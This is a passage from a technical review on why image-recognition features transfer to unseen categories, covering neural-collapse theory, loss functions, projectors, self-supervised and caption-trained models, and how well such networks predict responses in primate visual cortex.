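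Luthra and colleagues prove this for labellings that are statistically independent and have equally common classes. If each labelling has two classes, the distance between class means is the same in both labellings, and $\tilde V = 0.01$, then the cosine between the directions is at most 0.2, so they are at least 78 degrees apart. A network can therefore support many tasks at once by giving each factor its own direction.

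One experiment used synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels that varied independently in colour, background style, shape and size. A ResNet-18 was trained on them from scratch without labels, and the angles between the directions for different factors were measured. The directions overlapped substantially before training, but the overlap quickly fell to nearly zero for all the factors together during training.

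This is the clearest demonstration here that a network can learn shared factors and represent them separately. But the proof doesn't cover factors that depend on each other, as they usually do in real photographs. Polar bears, for example, usually appear with snow. The network also trained without labels, and one trained to name only the shapes wouldn't need the background style and might well discard it.

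### Directions learned from differences

Neither account so far describes how training creates the useful directions. Most mathematical work on neural collapse can't do so, because it treats the feature vectors as freely chosen numbers with no link to the images. Yoo and colleagues point out that such a model has no feature vector for a new image. They also criticise Galanti and colleagues for reasoning about very general families of functions instead of a specific network.

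Yoo and colleagues instead analyse a network simple enough to follow exactly. It has one layer of features with random starting weights, followed by a classifier, and it takes a single training step. The number of training images, the number of input values and the number of features all grow towards infinity in fixed proportion. In that limit, the features for an input $x$ split into two main parts:

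$$F(x) \approx F_0(x) + s(x)$$

$F_0$ is what the random starting weights give, and $s$ is what training added. The added part depends on $x$ only through the projections of $x$ onto what Yoo and colleagues call spike directions. Each pair of trained classes has one spike direction, which points along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. Training does nothing to separate two inputs that have the same projection onto every spike direction, so only $F_0$ can differ between them.

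A toy case with two input values shows the consequence. Train on two classes with averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They differ only along the first axis, so that is the only spike direction. Now take two pairs of unseen classes:

| Averages of the unseen classes | Positions on first axis | Positions on second axis | Trained on first pair only | After adding a trained pair at (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
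| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 | separate | separate |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.6 and −0.6 | do not separate | separate |

The second pair of unseen classes is 1.2 apart in the input, but a network trained on the first axis maps both to 0.8. It separates them only after training on classes that differ along the second axis. If the inputs had a third axis, adding a training pair that differed only along it would not help separate them.

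Yoo and colleagues describe the outcome in terms of cohesion, which is how similar the features of images from one unseen class are, and separability, which is how different the features of two unseen classes are. Cohesion rises as an unseen class lines up more closely with a spike direction. Separability also rises if the two unseen classes fall on opposite sides, meaning the network assigns them to different trained classes. But if the network assigns both to the same trained class, closer alignment makes them harder to tell apart. For example, a network trained only on cats and trucks might place lynxes and leopards in one tight cluster on the cat side, so tight clusters alone don't guarantee that a network can tell new categories apart.

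### Tests on synthetic data and photographs

On synthetic data, both quantities mostly followed the predictions. In another test, Yoo and colleagues trained small networks on different sets of spike directions and moved two inputs gradually apart. Training on a direction along which the inputs differed made the features respond more strongly to the change, and combining two such directions strengthened the response further. A direction at right angles to both inputs contributed little. Tests with more layers and more training steps showed the same general relationships.

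For real photographs, they used four collections (cars, birds, products and clothing), each with separate training and test categories. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, some from random weights and some from ImageNet weights, and scored each by Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour by features belongs to the same category. This score uses no readout, so it depends directly on how the features arrange the unseen categories.

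- Networks trained on the same kind of object as the test set did best in 29 of 32 comparisons.
- For some of the networks, they added ImageNet categories to the training set. Adding all of them had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones, such as ImageNet's vehicles for the car test. For cars and birds, adding the related categories improved networks that started from random weights.
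- When they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the categories in a collection, scores rose as related categories were added.
- They looked for unseen categories that the network assigned to the same trained category, and removed the redundant ones from the test. Compared with removing the same number at random, this raised the score by 2.3 points on average. It helped in about 83% of cases, with results between 12.7 points better and 6 points worse.

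The first and third results fit the theory but support it only weakly, since almost any explanation of transfer would predict that learning some birds helps with others. Adding categories also added photographs, as in Galanti and colleagues' experiments. The second result is more informative because the full set of ImageNet categories in the car test came with about 82,000 photographs, yet the unrelated categories brought no clear benefit. The last result is the most distinctive because only a theory in which unseen categories can collide on one trained category predicts it, although the average effect is small.

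### How far a one-step network is from a real one

The proofs cover one training step in a network with one layer of features, and the results on cohesion and separability assume two trained classes with simple bell-shaped inputs. Yoo and colleagues also assume that certain terms in their formulas add up to a positive number, which they found numerically but haven't proved. Their predictions matched small networks less closely than large ones.

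A less obvious problem is that the spike directions are differences between average inputs. The average of all husky photographs is close to a grey-brown blur, and the difference between two such blurs contains almost no information about ears or coats. The theory makes more sense for a deep network if "input" means the responses of a lower layer, which may already have separate features for ears and coats. That extension is reasonable, but the proofs don't cover it.

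The theory is also too pessimistic about distant categories. It predicts that if a new image is at right angles to every spike direction, its learned features will be no better than random ones. But learned features beat random ones even across Yosinski and colleagues' split between man-made and natural categories, and they remained useful on the most distant level of ImageNet-CoG. This is probably partly because photographs of almost anything share edges, textures and shading, so few are at right angles to everything a network has learned. A readout fitted on hundreds of labelled images can also use small differences that a nearest-neighbour test would miss.

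### What the theories predict about the number of categories

For Galanti and colleagues, the number of trained categories matters in itself, since each one is another draw from the population. In Yoo and colleagues' account, a new category helps only if it adds a difference that the new task needs. These predictions diverge most when the extra categories are unlike the task:

| Change to the training set | Galanti and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues | What experiments found |
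|---|---|---|---|
| More categories of the same mix | Error limit falls as one over the square root of the number | Gain while they add useful differences | Large gains at first, then small ones |
| Unrelated categories added | Not covered | No gain | No clear gain, and small losses in some tests |
| Similar categories merged under one label | Higher error limit, since there are fewer categories | Loss of the differences between the merged categories | Small losses on average, larger where the new task needs those differences |

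Yoo and colleagues' account fits the evidence better overall. It explains why adding categories to a handful helps so much, while adding them to several hundred helps little. A set of $C$ classes can provide at most $C-1$ independent directions of difference, and 120 dog breeds probably provide far fewer than that, because they differ from one another in similar ways. Once the training categories cover the main ways in which the new ones differ, adding more helps little. This would explain why AlexNet's performance dropped so little when Huh and colleagues merged its labels, and why moving to ImageNet-21K helped far more with flowers than with pets.

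Neither theory explains why extra categories sometimes do harm. In Yoo and colleagues' analysis, an unrelated category neither helps nor hurts, but Huh and colleagues saw small losses. The analysis assumes infinitely wide layers, which never run out of features, and this may be why it misses the harm that seems to occur in a network as small as AlexNet.

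## Are category labels needed, and can training on them too hard hurt transfer?

A network doesn't need category labels to learn features that transfer. Labels work well, but training that separates the labelled categories too sharply makes the features worse for new categories. This harm was easy to miss because such training slightly improved results on ImageNet, and many researchers tested their new training methods only there.

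### Better on ImageNet, usually better elsewhere

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 convolutional networks on the 12 web-collected datasets that Fang and colleagues later set against practical tasks. The networks scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet-1K. The researchers used each one in three ways and measured how closely accuracy on the new datasets followed accuracy on ImageNet:

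| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear readout on frozen features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| Same design, trained from random weights on the new dataset alone | 0.55 |

They converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, before averaging, because a one-point gain is a larger improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

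The networks in the last row were not trained on ImageNet, so the 0.55 correlation reflects the quality of the designs themselves. The correlation was 0.86 on datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but only 0.29 on the smaller ones, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

The 0.99 correlation appeared only after the researchers had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used the versions that other teams had released, the correlation for frozen features was low. They traced the low correlation to four common training settings. These included label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right category slightly less than full probability and spread the rest over the others, and dropout, which switches off random features during training. Together the four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they changed frozen-feature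 transfer by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

Two datasets gained almost nothing from ImageNet training, even with fine-tuning. On 196 kinds of car, one of the best networks reached 93.3% accuracy starting from ImageNet weights and 92.7% starting from random ones. On 100 kinds of aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car dataset does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only 10 broad types, so its labels never required a network to tell one make of sports car from another. This fits Yoo and colleagues' theory, in which training helps a network only with the differences that separate the trained categories. Across the datasets, though, fine-tuned networks got close to their final accuracy in about a seventeenth of the steps that networks starting from random weights needed.

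### Losses that pull categories apart

A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. The usual one for recognition, softmax cross-entropy, turns the category scores into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the right category a low probability. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-1K with each of nine losses (softmax cross-entropy and eight alternatives). They then fitted linear readouts to the frozen features on eight other datasets.

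They also measured how tightly each network clusters its trained categories. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. Class separation is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two images of the same category and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. If categories made no difference to the features, $R^2$ would be 0. If every image of a category had the same feature vector, it would be 1. The last three columns of the table give readout accuracy on new datasets.

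| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars (%) | Food (%) | Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid (a separate yes or no for each category) | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 73.4 | 92.5 |
| Softmax with a penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax (scores depend only on angles) | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 91.1 |
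| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 84.7 |

Every alternative loss except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a statistically reliable margin, though never by more than 0.9 points. On cars, every alternative did worse than softmax, by 4 to 45 points. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with worse average transfer (rank correlation −0.93).

With softmax, two images of the same ImageNet category are on average 65% as far apart as two images picked from anywhere in the collection. With squared error, the figure is about 15%. Pulling all sports cars towards one point makes them easier to tell from minivans, which is what the ImageNet score measures. But it also shrinks the differences among sports cars, and classifying the car dataset depends on those differences. The network discards variation within a category because that variation doesn't help with the training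 task, but recognizing a new category may depend on it.

Nine losses differ from each other in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that separation causes the harm. A stronger test varied one setting of a single loss. Cosine softmax has a temperature, and Kornblith and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave greater class separation:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars (%) | Flowers (%) |
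|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 | 87.4 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 | 78.3 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

The network that did worst on ImageNet had the best features for cars and flowers. Above a temperature of about 0.04, separating the categories further kept reducing transfer without improving ImageNet accuracy.

Pets is an exception, but it supports the explanation because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet categories. On Pets, slightly more separation improved the score. Features with more separation also did better when the researchers discarded the ImageNet classifier and fitted a new one for the same 1,000 categories on 40,000 images the networks hadn't trained on. The researchers describe such features as "overfit" to the training categories, as opposed to the training images.

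Fine-tuning removes most of the problem. After fine-tuning, average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses, with softmax at 86.2%. The choice of loss had affected only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers a lot. So the problem matters mainly when features are frozen, as they are in nearly all of this field's tests of generality. CutMix and similar methods did poorly on the distant levels of ImageNet-CoG, which looks like the same effect, although that benchmark didn't measure class separation.

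### Is neural collapse good for transfer?

Neural collapse, in which all training images of a class end up at nearly one point, is the extreme case of class separation. Papyan and colleagues suggested that it makes networks generalise better, and Galanti and colleagues used it to explain transfer. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran dispute both claims in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*.

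They first distinguish collapse on the training images from collapse on new images of the same categories. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the spread within each class fell almost to zero for training images but stayed well above zero for new ones. The same gap appeared with other networks and four other datasets. The two kinds of collapse can also move in opposite directions: when they increased the training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, new images clustered more tightly and training images less tightly.

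They also give a thought experiment in which ten kinds of object are labeled only "animal" or "object", with five kinds in each group. If the network collapsed fully, on new images as well, it would map every picture to one of two points. A readout could then tell which group a picture belongs to but would have to guess among the five kinds in that group, so it couldn't get more than 20% right on the original ten.

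Real networks don't collapse that far, so the researchers tested a milder case. They trained ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with two labels, saved the weights at several points in training, and fine-tuned each saved network to distinguish the eight object categories grouped under those labels. Networks that had collapsed more before fine-tuning reached lower final accuracy. A small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned on all ten digits, showed the same pattern. Here the harm remained after fine-tuning, unlike in the comparison of losses, perhaps because two labels leave so little for the earlier layers to learn.

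This doesn't contradict Galanti and colleagues' theorem. Their upper limit on error shrinks as the number of trained categories grows, and with only two it gives no guarantee. They also found that clustering on new images tightened as they added categories. Hui and colleagues reply that tightening is not collapse, since for any fixed number of training images, the spread on new images levels off above zero. The experiments do rule out the simple reading that more collapse on the training images means better features.

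### An extra network to throw away

If the damage happens near the classifier, one remedy is to add layers there and discard them after training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) found this remedy in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* by asking why self-supervised networks often transferred better than label-trained ones.

They divided ImageNet-1K by meaning. The training set had 652 categories, mostly living things. The test set had the other 348, which WordNet lists under "instrumentality", a heading that covers devices, vehicles and furniture. They trained ResNet-50 on the training set, froze it, and fitted readouts for the test set on the output of each of the network's five stages.

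After each of the first four stages, the label-trained network was more accurate on the unseen categories than three self-supervised networks. Between the fourth and fifth stages, its accuracy fell, while two of the self-supervised networks kept improving. Those two had a projector, a small network between the last stage and the loss, which the label-trained network lacked. A projector typically has two layers of weighted sums, and researchers discard it after training.

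Wang and colleagues then added or removed the projector in each method. These are the accuracies on the 348 unseen categories after 300 passes through the training images:

| Training method | Without projector (%) | With projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 54.4 | 64.1 |
| BYOL (no labels) | 39.0 | 62.3 |
| MoCo v1 (no labels) | 54.1 | 59.2 |

Much of the apparent advantage of training without labels came from the projector. With a projector, the label-trained network was 1.8 points ahead of BYOL, a method that trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for a different crop of the same photograph.

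The projector also changed the effect of longer training. Going from 100 passes to 300 lowered the plain label-trained network from 55.9% to 54.4% but raised the one with a projector from 63.1% to 64.1%. Training the classifier pushes each category into a tight cluster, and without a projector this happens directly in the features that people later reuse. A projector can do the tightening instead, so the layers beneath it keep more variation within each category.

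Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem showing that tightening the clusters of the trained categories improves transfer to new categories up to a threshold and then hurts it. The threshold comes earlier when the new categories are further from the trained ones, so a network meant for distant tasks should keep looser clusters. In a separate test on twelve datasets, including chest X-rays, crop diseases and handwritten characters, the projector raised the average readout score of a network trained on all of ImageNet-1K from 75.9% to 81.7%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images reduced the gain to about one point.

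Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, showed that the depth of the projector works like a dial. They come from the team that built ImageNet-CoG, and they measured transfer as average log odds over its five levels and eight other datasets, where higher is better. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K's labels:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Transfer (log odds) |
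|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| With many crops of each photograph | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| Many crops, projector with 1 hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| Many crops, projector with 2 hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| Many crops, projector with 3 hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 |

A projector with one hidden layer improved transfer a great deal without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Deeper projectors improved transfer a little more but lowered ImageNet accuracy. Many of the supervised models did better on both transfer and ImageNet than DINO, then the leading self-supervised ResNet-50. Because the supervised models and DINO were trained on the same photographs, this is fairly strong evidence that labels don't harm transfer in themselves.

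The two teams agree on the remedy but only partly on why it works. Wang and colleagues credit the variation that remains within each category. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that the spread within categories on the new datasets didn't predict transfer, but the share of near-zero features did. Networks with fewer of these features transferred better, and projectors greatly reduced their number. The loss comparison showed a similar pattern. With softmax, 93% of the last layer's features were above zero for a typical image, compared with fewer than 25% for cosine softmax and squared error.

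### Training without category labels

DINOv3's image-level training shows how a network can learn without any labels:

1. Cut each photograph into ten crops.
2. Feed the crops to two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. A disposable network on top of each copy compares the feature vector with 256,000 learned reference points, called prototypes, and gives a score for each.
3. Adjust the student so that its scores for one crop match the teacher's scores for another crop of the same photograph.
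4. Update the teacher's weights as a running average of the student's, and repeat.

A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its tail share few pixels, so the student can match them only through features that depend on what the photograph shows. The network could satisfy step 3 by giving every image the same vector, so an extra term in the loss pushes the feature vectors in a batch apart. The disposable parts have the same purpose as Wang and colleagues' projector. Siméoni and colleagues write that these parts allow "some specialization of features" before the loss.

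Image-text training, the method behind CLIP, matches each picture with its caption instead of a category. SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, the leading models of this kind in 2025, trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Captions are still human supervision, but they aren't limited to a fixed list of categories and can mention anything in the picture.

### How current models compare on frozen features

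Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the largest versions of these models. For comparison, they listed published results for ViT-22B, a Google network trained on three to four billion labeled images, though those results came from a slightly different procedure. The ObjectNet column shows how well a readout fitted on ImageNet classifies deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects. The landmarks column shows how well the features, without a readout, find other photographs of the same Oxford building.

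| Model | Supervision | ImageNet-1K | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 (species) | Oxford landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | category labels | 89.5 | 74.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | none | 88.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 | none | 87.3 | 66.4 | 86.1 | 58.2 |
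| Web-DINO | none | 85.9 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 31.2 |

The label-trained network leads DINOv3 by 1.1 points on ImageNet but trails it by 4.7 on ObjectNet. DINOv3 also has the best score on species. The Perception Encoder has a slightly higher average than DINOv3 over twelve smaller datasets of scenes, objects and textures (94.5% versus 93.0%).

The models differ most on landmarks. Captions seldom identify the church in a photograph, so image-text training probably discards differences between individual buildings, just as ImageNet's labels omit differences between sports cars. Training a model to match crops of one photograph doesn't push it to discard those differences. But training without labels isn't enough, since Web-DINO, which has about as many weights as DINOv3, does no better on landmarks than the Perception Encoder.

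*CanViT* later reported new readouts for the five smaller DINOv3 transformers, with accuracies that match or beat those Siméoni and colleagues published. Gains on ImageNet have become small. *CODI* (2026), a self-supervised method, beat DINOv2 by 1.0 point on a linear readout with a large transformer.

Training on captions still has an advantage when labelled images are scarce. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* compares readouts on 11 datasets, using two networks of similar size. The image-text network also uses the category names.

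| Labelled images per category | DINOv3, images only (%) | Perception Encoder, images and names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 82.7 |
| 16 | 86.2 | 88.0 |

The gap shrinks from about 21 points to 2. A simple model in the same paper explains why. It treats a name as a noisy hint about where the category's average image lies. With $n$ labelled images whose average vector is $\bar x$, and a name whose vector is $t$, the best estimate of the category's centre is

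$$\hat m = \frac{n\,\bar x + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the spread of images within a category and $\tau^2$ measures how far names are from their targets. The name therefore counts as $\kappa$ extra images. For image-text models, $\kappa$ was between 4 and 8. If $\kappa$ is 4, the name gets 80% of the weight with one labelled image and 20% with sixteen. So DINOv3's disadvantage with one image probably comes mostly from not having the name, and only a little from worse features.

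### Are many categories the cause?

These results weaken the claim that networks must train on many categories to learn general features. Such training is enough, as ImageNet networks have shown since 2012, but networks trained without categories now do as well on most tests of frozen features. Categories would still matter if self-supervised training depended on something like them. DINOv3's 256,000 prototypes somewhat resemble unnamed categories, since training sorts photographs among them. But BYOL has no prototypes, and it still came within two points of label-trained features on Wang and colleagues' unseen instruments.

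Wide variety in the training pictures seems to matter more, along with a training task that requires the network to keep the differences among them. Siméoni and colleagues' comparison of raw and curated web images supports the point about variety. For one of the curated sets, they grouped the images by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, without using category labels, so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. This alone raised accuracy on iNaturalist species by 11.2 points over raw images, but accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.6. The gain from variety is similar to what ImageNet-21K's extra categories brought for flowers, which suggests that some of the benefit credited to categories comes from the pictures added with them.

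However, human categories still played a part. One in ten of DINOv3's training steps used only ImageNet-1K photographs, and the grouping by similarity relied on DINOv2, whose makers had picked training images that resembled those in chosen datasets. A network that trains on such pictures without their labels still benefits from people's choices of what kinds of things to photograph, and in what proportion.

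## Do networks trained on some categories predict how visual cortex responds to others?

They do, at least in monkeys and for fairly ordinary objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tuned a network on one set of object categories. Its features predicted about half of the explainable variation in how IT cortex responds to objects from eight other categories, roughly twice as much as the best earlier model. Critics have since argued that such predictions are weak evidence that a network works the way the cortex does. Most of their objections concern that inference and don't dispute the 2014 result.

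### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Both standard methods start from recordings of the brain's responses to a set of images. Yamins and colleagues implanted electrode arrays in two macaques and showed them each image for 100 milliseconds while they held their gaze still. An electrode often picks up several nearby neurons, so researchers refer to recorded sites rather than neurons. A site's response to an image is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears. The team recorded 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

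Neural predictivity measures how well a network's features predict the response of each site:

1. Run the same images through the network and store the features of one layer.
2. Take some of the images and find the weights $c_i$ that best reproduce the site's responses as a weighted sum of features, where $m_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for image $x$:

$$\hat r(x) = c_1 m_1(x) + c_2 m_2(x) + \dots + c_n m_n(x)$$

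3. Use those weights to predict the site's responses to images left out of step 2, and compute the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual responses.
4. Square $r$ to get the share of variance explained, and correct it for noise.
5. Repeat for every site and take the median.

Step 2 uses the same kind of linear readout as the engineering tests, but it predicts a firing rate instead of a category. The network's weights stay frozen. Some fitting is unavoidable because neurons don't correspond one to one with network units, or with neurons in another monkey.

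The noise correction is needed because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears, and no model can predict the random part. Researchers estimate the repeatable part by splitting the presentations of each image into two halves, averaging the responses within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across images. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation $h$ understates how reliable the full average is. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts it:

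$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

A perfect model could explain at most a share $\rho$ of the variance in the recorded averages, so the corrected score is $r^2/\rho$. If $h$ is 0.6, then $\rho$ is 0.75. A model whose predictions correlate with the responses at $r = 0.6$ then explains 36% of the raw variance and 48% of the explainable variance.

Representational similarity compares two systems by whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons to units. For each pair of images (4,560 pairs for 96 images), one computes how different the two response patterns are, first across the recorded sites and then across the network's features. The score is the correlation between these two sets of distances. Suppose the distances in IT are 0.3 for cat and dog, 0.8 for dog and mug, and 0.9 for cat and mug, while those in a network are 0.1,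 0.5 and 0.6. The order is the same in both, so a rank correlation gives a perfect score.

This method can use a network's features as they are, without fitting weights. That makes it stricter than neural predictivity in one respect. A network that has all the right features in the wrong proportions will score badly, whereas in neural predictivity the fitted weights can correct the proportions.

### Better recognition went with better prediction

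Yamins and colleagues made 5,760 images from 64 computer-modelled objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They varied each object's position, size and angle and placed it on a randomly chosen natural scene, so that the background gave no clue to the category.

They then generated thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers. Each network's design depended on 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the area each unit covers. The researchers did not train the individual filter weights but drew them at random, from ranges that were also among the settings. They chose 2,016 networks at random, then searched for 2,043 more that were good at sorting the test images into the eight categories and 1,876 more that were good at predicting IT.

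In all three groups, networks that categorised better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for the random draws and 0.78 for the networks optimised for categorisation. The best networks optimised for categorisation predicted IT as well as those selected for predicting IT, but the networks selected for predicting IT did not categorise as well. None of the 57 settings correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as categorisation performance did, so a simple property such as the size of the units' receptive fields can't explain the link.

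This result was important for neuroscience because it suggested that researchers could find a model of IT without fitting the model's internals to neural data, which are scarce. But the search for good categorisers used the same eight categories as the recordings, so the result isn't evidence about unseen categories. Yamins and colleagues needed another network to test those.

### A network tuned on different objects

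None of these small networks was good enough at the hard version of the task, in which objects could rotate by up to 180 degrees and appear anywhere in the frame. A linear classifier on the IT sites matched human accuracy at every level of difficulty, while one on the V4 sites did so only when the objects varied little. HMAX, a hand-built model of the ventral stream, did worse than V4 on the hard version even though the researchers had trained it on the test images.

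They therefore built a larger network using hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), which combines several deeper networks and repeatedly searches for components that handle the cases earlier ones got wrong. The search used a separate "screening" set of images. These also showed objects on random backgrounds, but the objects belonged to entirely different categories, none of the backgrounds were reused, and the lighting and noise differed widely. The resulting network had four layers, with 1,250 features in the top layer.

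After tuning the network, Yamins and colleagues froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its features for the eight test categories, which is the standard transfer test in machine vision. The network matched the monkey IT sites on categorisation, even at the highest level of variation.

The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly double the best comparison model. Each layer predicted IT better than the one below it, but the third layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for a hand-built model of V2. Nobody had tuned that layer to resemble V4, or to do anything except provide input to the layer above.

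Many IT sites respond more to some categories than others, so any model that categorises well might predict IT. One site in the study preferred chairs and another preferred faces, so knowing that an image shows a face would help to predict the second. Yamins and colleagues tested this with an ideal observer, an imaginary model that receives the correct category of every image. Although it categorises perfectly and the network does not, it predicted IT significantly less well than the network. It did predict IT better than chance, but it hardly predicted V4 at all. The network's features must therefore capture differences between images of the same category, such as how an object is turned.

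### Where the categories were new

The word "unseen" can apply at two points in this kind of study. The network may never have learned the tested categories, or the weights that link its features to the neurons may come from images of other categories. The three main tests differ in this:

| Test | Categories used to tune the network | Categories used to fit the weights | Categories used for the score |
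|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks optimised to categorise | The eight test categories | The same eight | The same eight, new images |
| HMO network, single sites | Entirely different ones | The eight test categories | The same eight, new images |
| HMO network, half the categories held out | Entirely different ones | Four of the eight | The other four |

The 48.5% comes from the second row. The network had not been trained on the eight categories, but the 1,250 weights used to predict each site's responses were fitted on images from all of them. Some of the success could therefore come from learning how a particular site responds to chairs, for example.

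The test in the third row rules out that possibility. Yamins and colleagues fitted each site's weights on images from half the categories, used them to predict the site's responses to the other half, and combined the predictions for all the sites into a simulated IT population. They then compared the simulated and real populations by representational similarity. The simulated population still captured the similarities among IT's responses to the held-out objects, as it did when they instead held out half the objects in every category.

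Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to using new categories throughout, and its result is good. But it is lenient in one respect, because it compares whole objects, each shown in many images, so errors on individual images and sites can average out. Yamins and colleagues interpret this averaging more optimistically. When they fitted the weights on all the categories, the simulated population came close to the limit set by noise in the recordings, even though the single-site predictions missed half the variance. They infer that much of the missing half may not matter for recognising objects.

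The new categories were also new in a fairly mild sense. Both image sets show single objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, so the network was tested on new categories but mostly on the same kind of picture it had trained on. Yamins and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets have "high-level commonalities".

### Networks trained on ImageNet

Two other papers from 2014 made similar comparisons with networks trained on photographs. Besides the hand-built models described earlier, Cadieu and colleagues tested Krizhevsky's network, a successor to it by Zeiler and Fergus, and the HMO network. Their main concern was to make the comparison fair, since a network has thousands of noiseless features and an electrode array provides only 168 noisy ones, which favours the network in a direct comparison of accuracy. They therefore used only as many network features as there were recorded sites and matched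 the noise level in the recordings.

Cadieu and colleagues also replaced the single accuracy score with a curve showing how precisely a classifier can separate the categories as it is allowed an increasingly complicated boundary between them. Good features permit high precision with a simple boundary. On this measure the newest networks matched IT, and the networks that did best were also better at predicting the responses of individual IT sites. The researchers wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the networks use mechanisms like the brain's, but that poor performance no longer ruled this out.

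In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used representational similarity to compare 37 sets of model features with recordings from monkey IT and functional MRI of human IT. The test images were 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, faces and bodies. IT in both species separates living from non-living things and groups human faces with animal faces. Models built without category labels didn't reproduce either pattern, although several grouped the human faces together, which look much alike.

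Krizhevsky's network, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, was the best match to human IT. Its higher layers matched better than its lower ones, but none reached the limit set by noise. The researchers then used 884 other images to find the combinations of its features that best separate living from non-living things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects. After they added these combinations and adjusted the weight of each layer, the match reached the limit.

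So the network contained the distinctions that IT emphasises, but it didn't give them the same prominence. This probably also explains why the HMO network came so close to the noise limit on the same kind of measure, since Yamins and colleagues had fitted weights to the neurons before comparing populations, while Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte at first had not. The title's claim about unsupervised models applies only to hand-designed or lightly trained models from before 2014, not to the self-supervised networks that came later.

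### Can a weighted sum favour the wrong network?

Fitted weights make up for a network's wrong proportions, but if they can make up for a lot, quite different networks may end up with similar scores. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found this in real recordings, where IT scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 among networks of very different design.

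One possible reason is that all of these designs are about equally good models of IT, and another is that the test can't tell them apart. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers as if they were neurons, using 3,200 images of synthetic objects like those in the monkey studies, and fitted six candidate networks to these recordings. One candidate had the same design as the target but had started its training from different random weights, so a reliable test should pick it.

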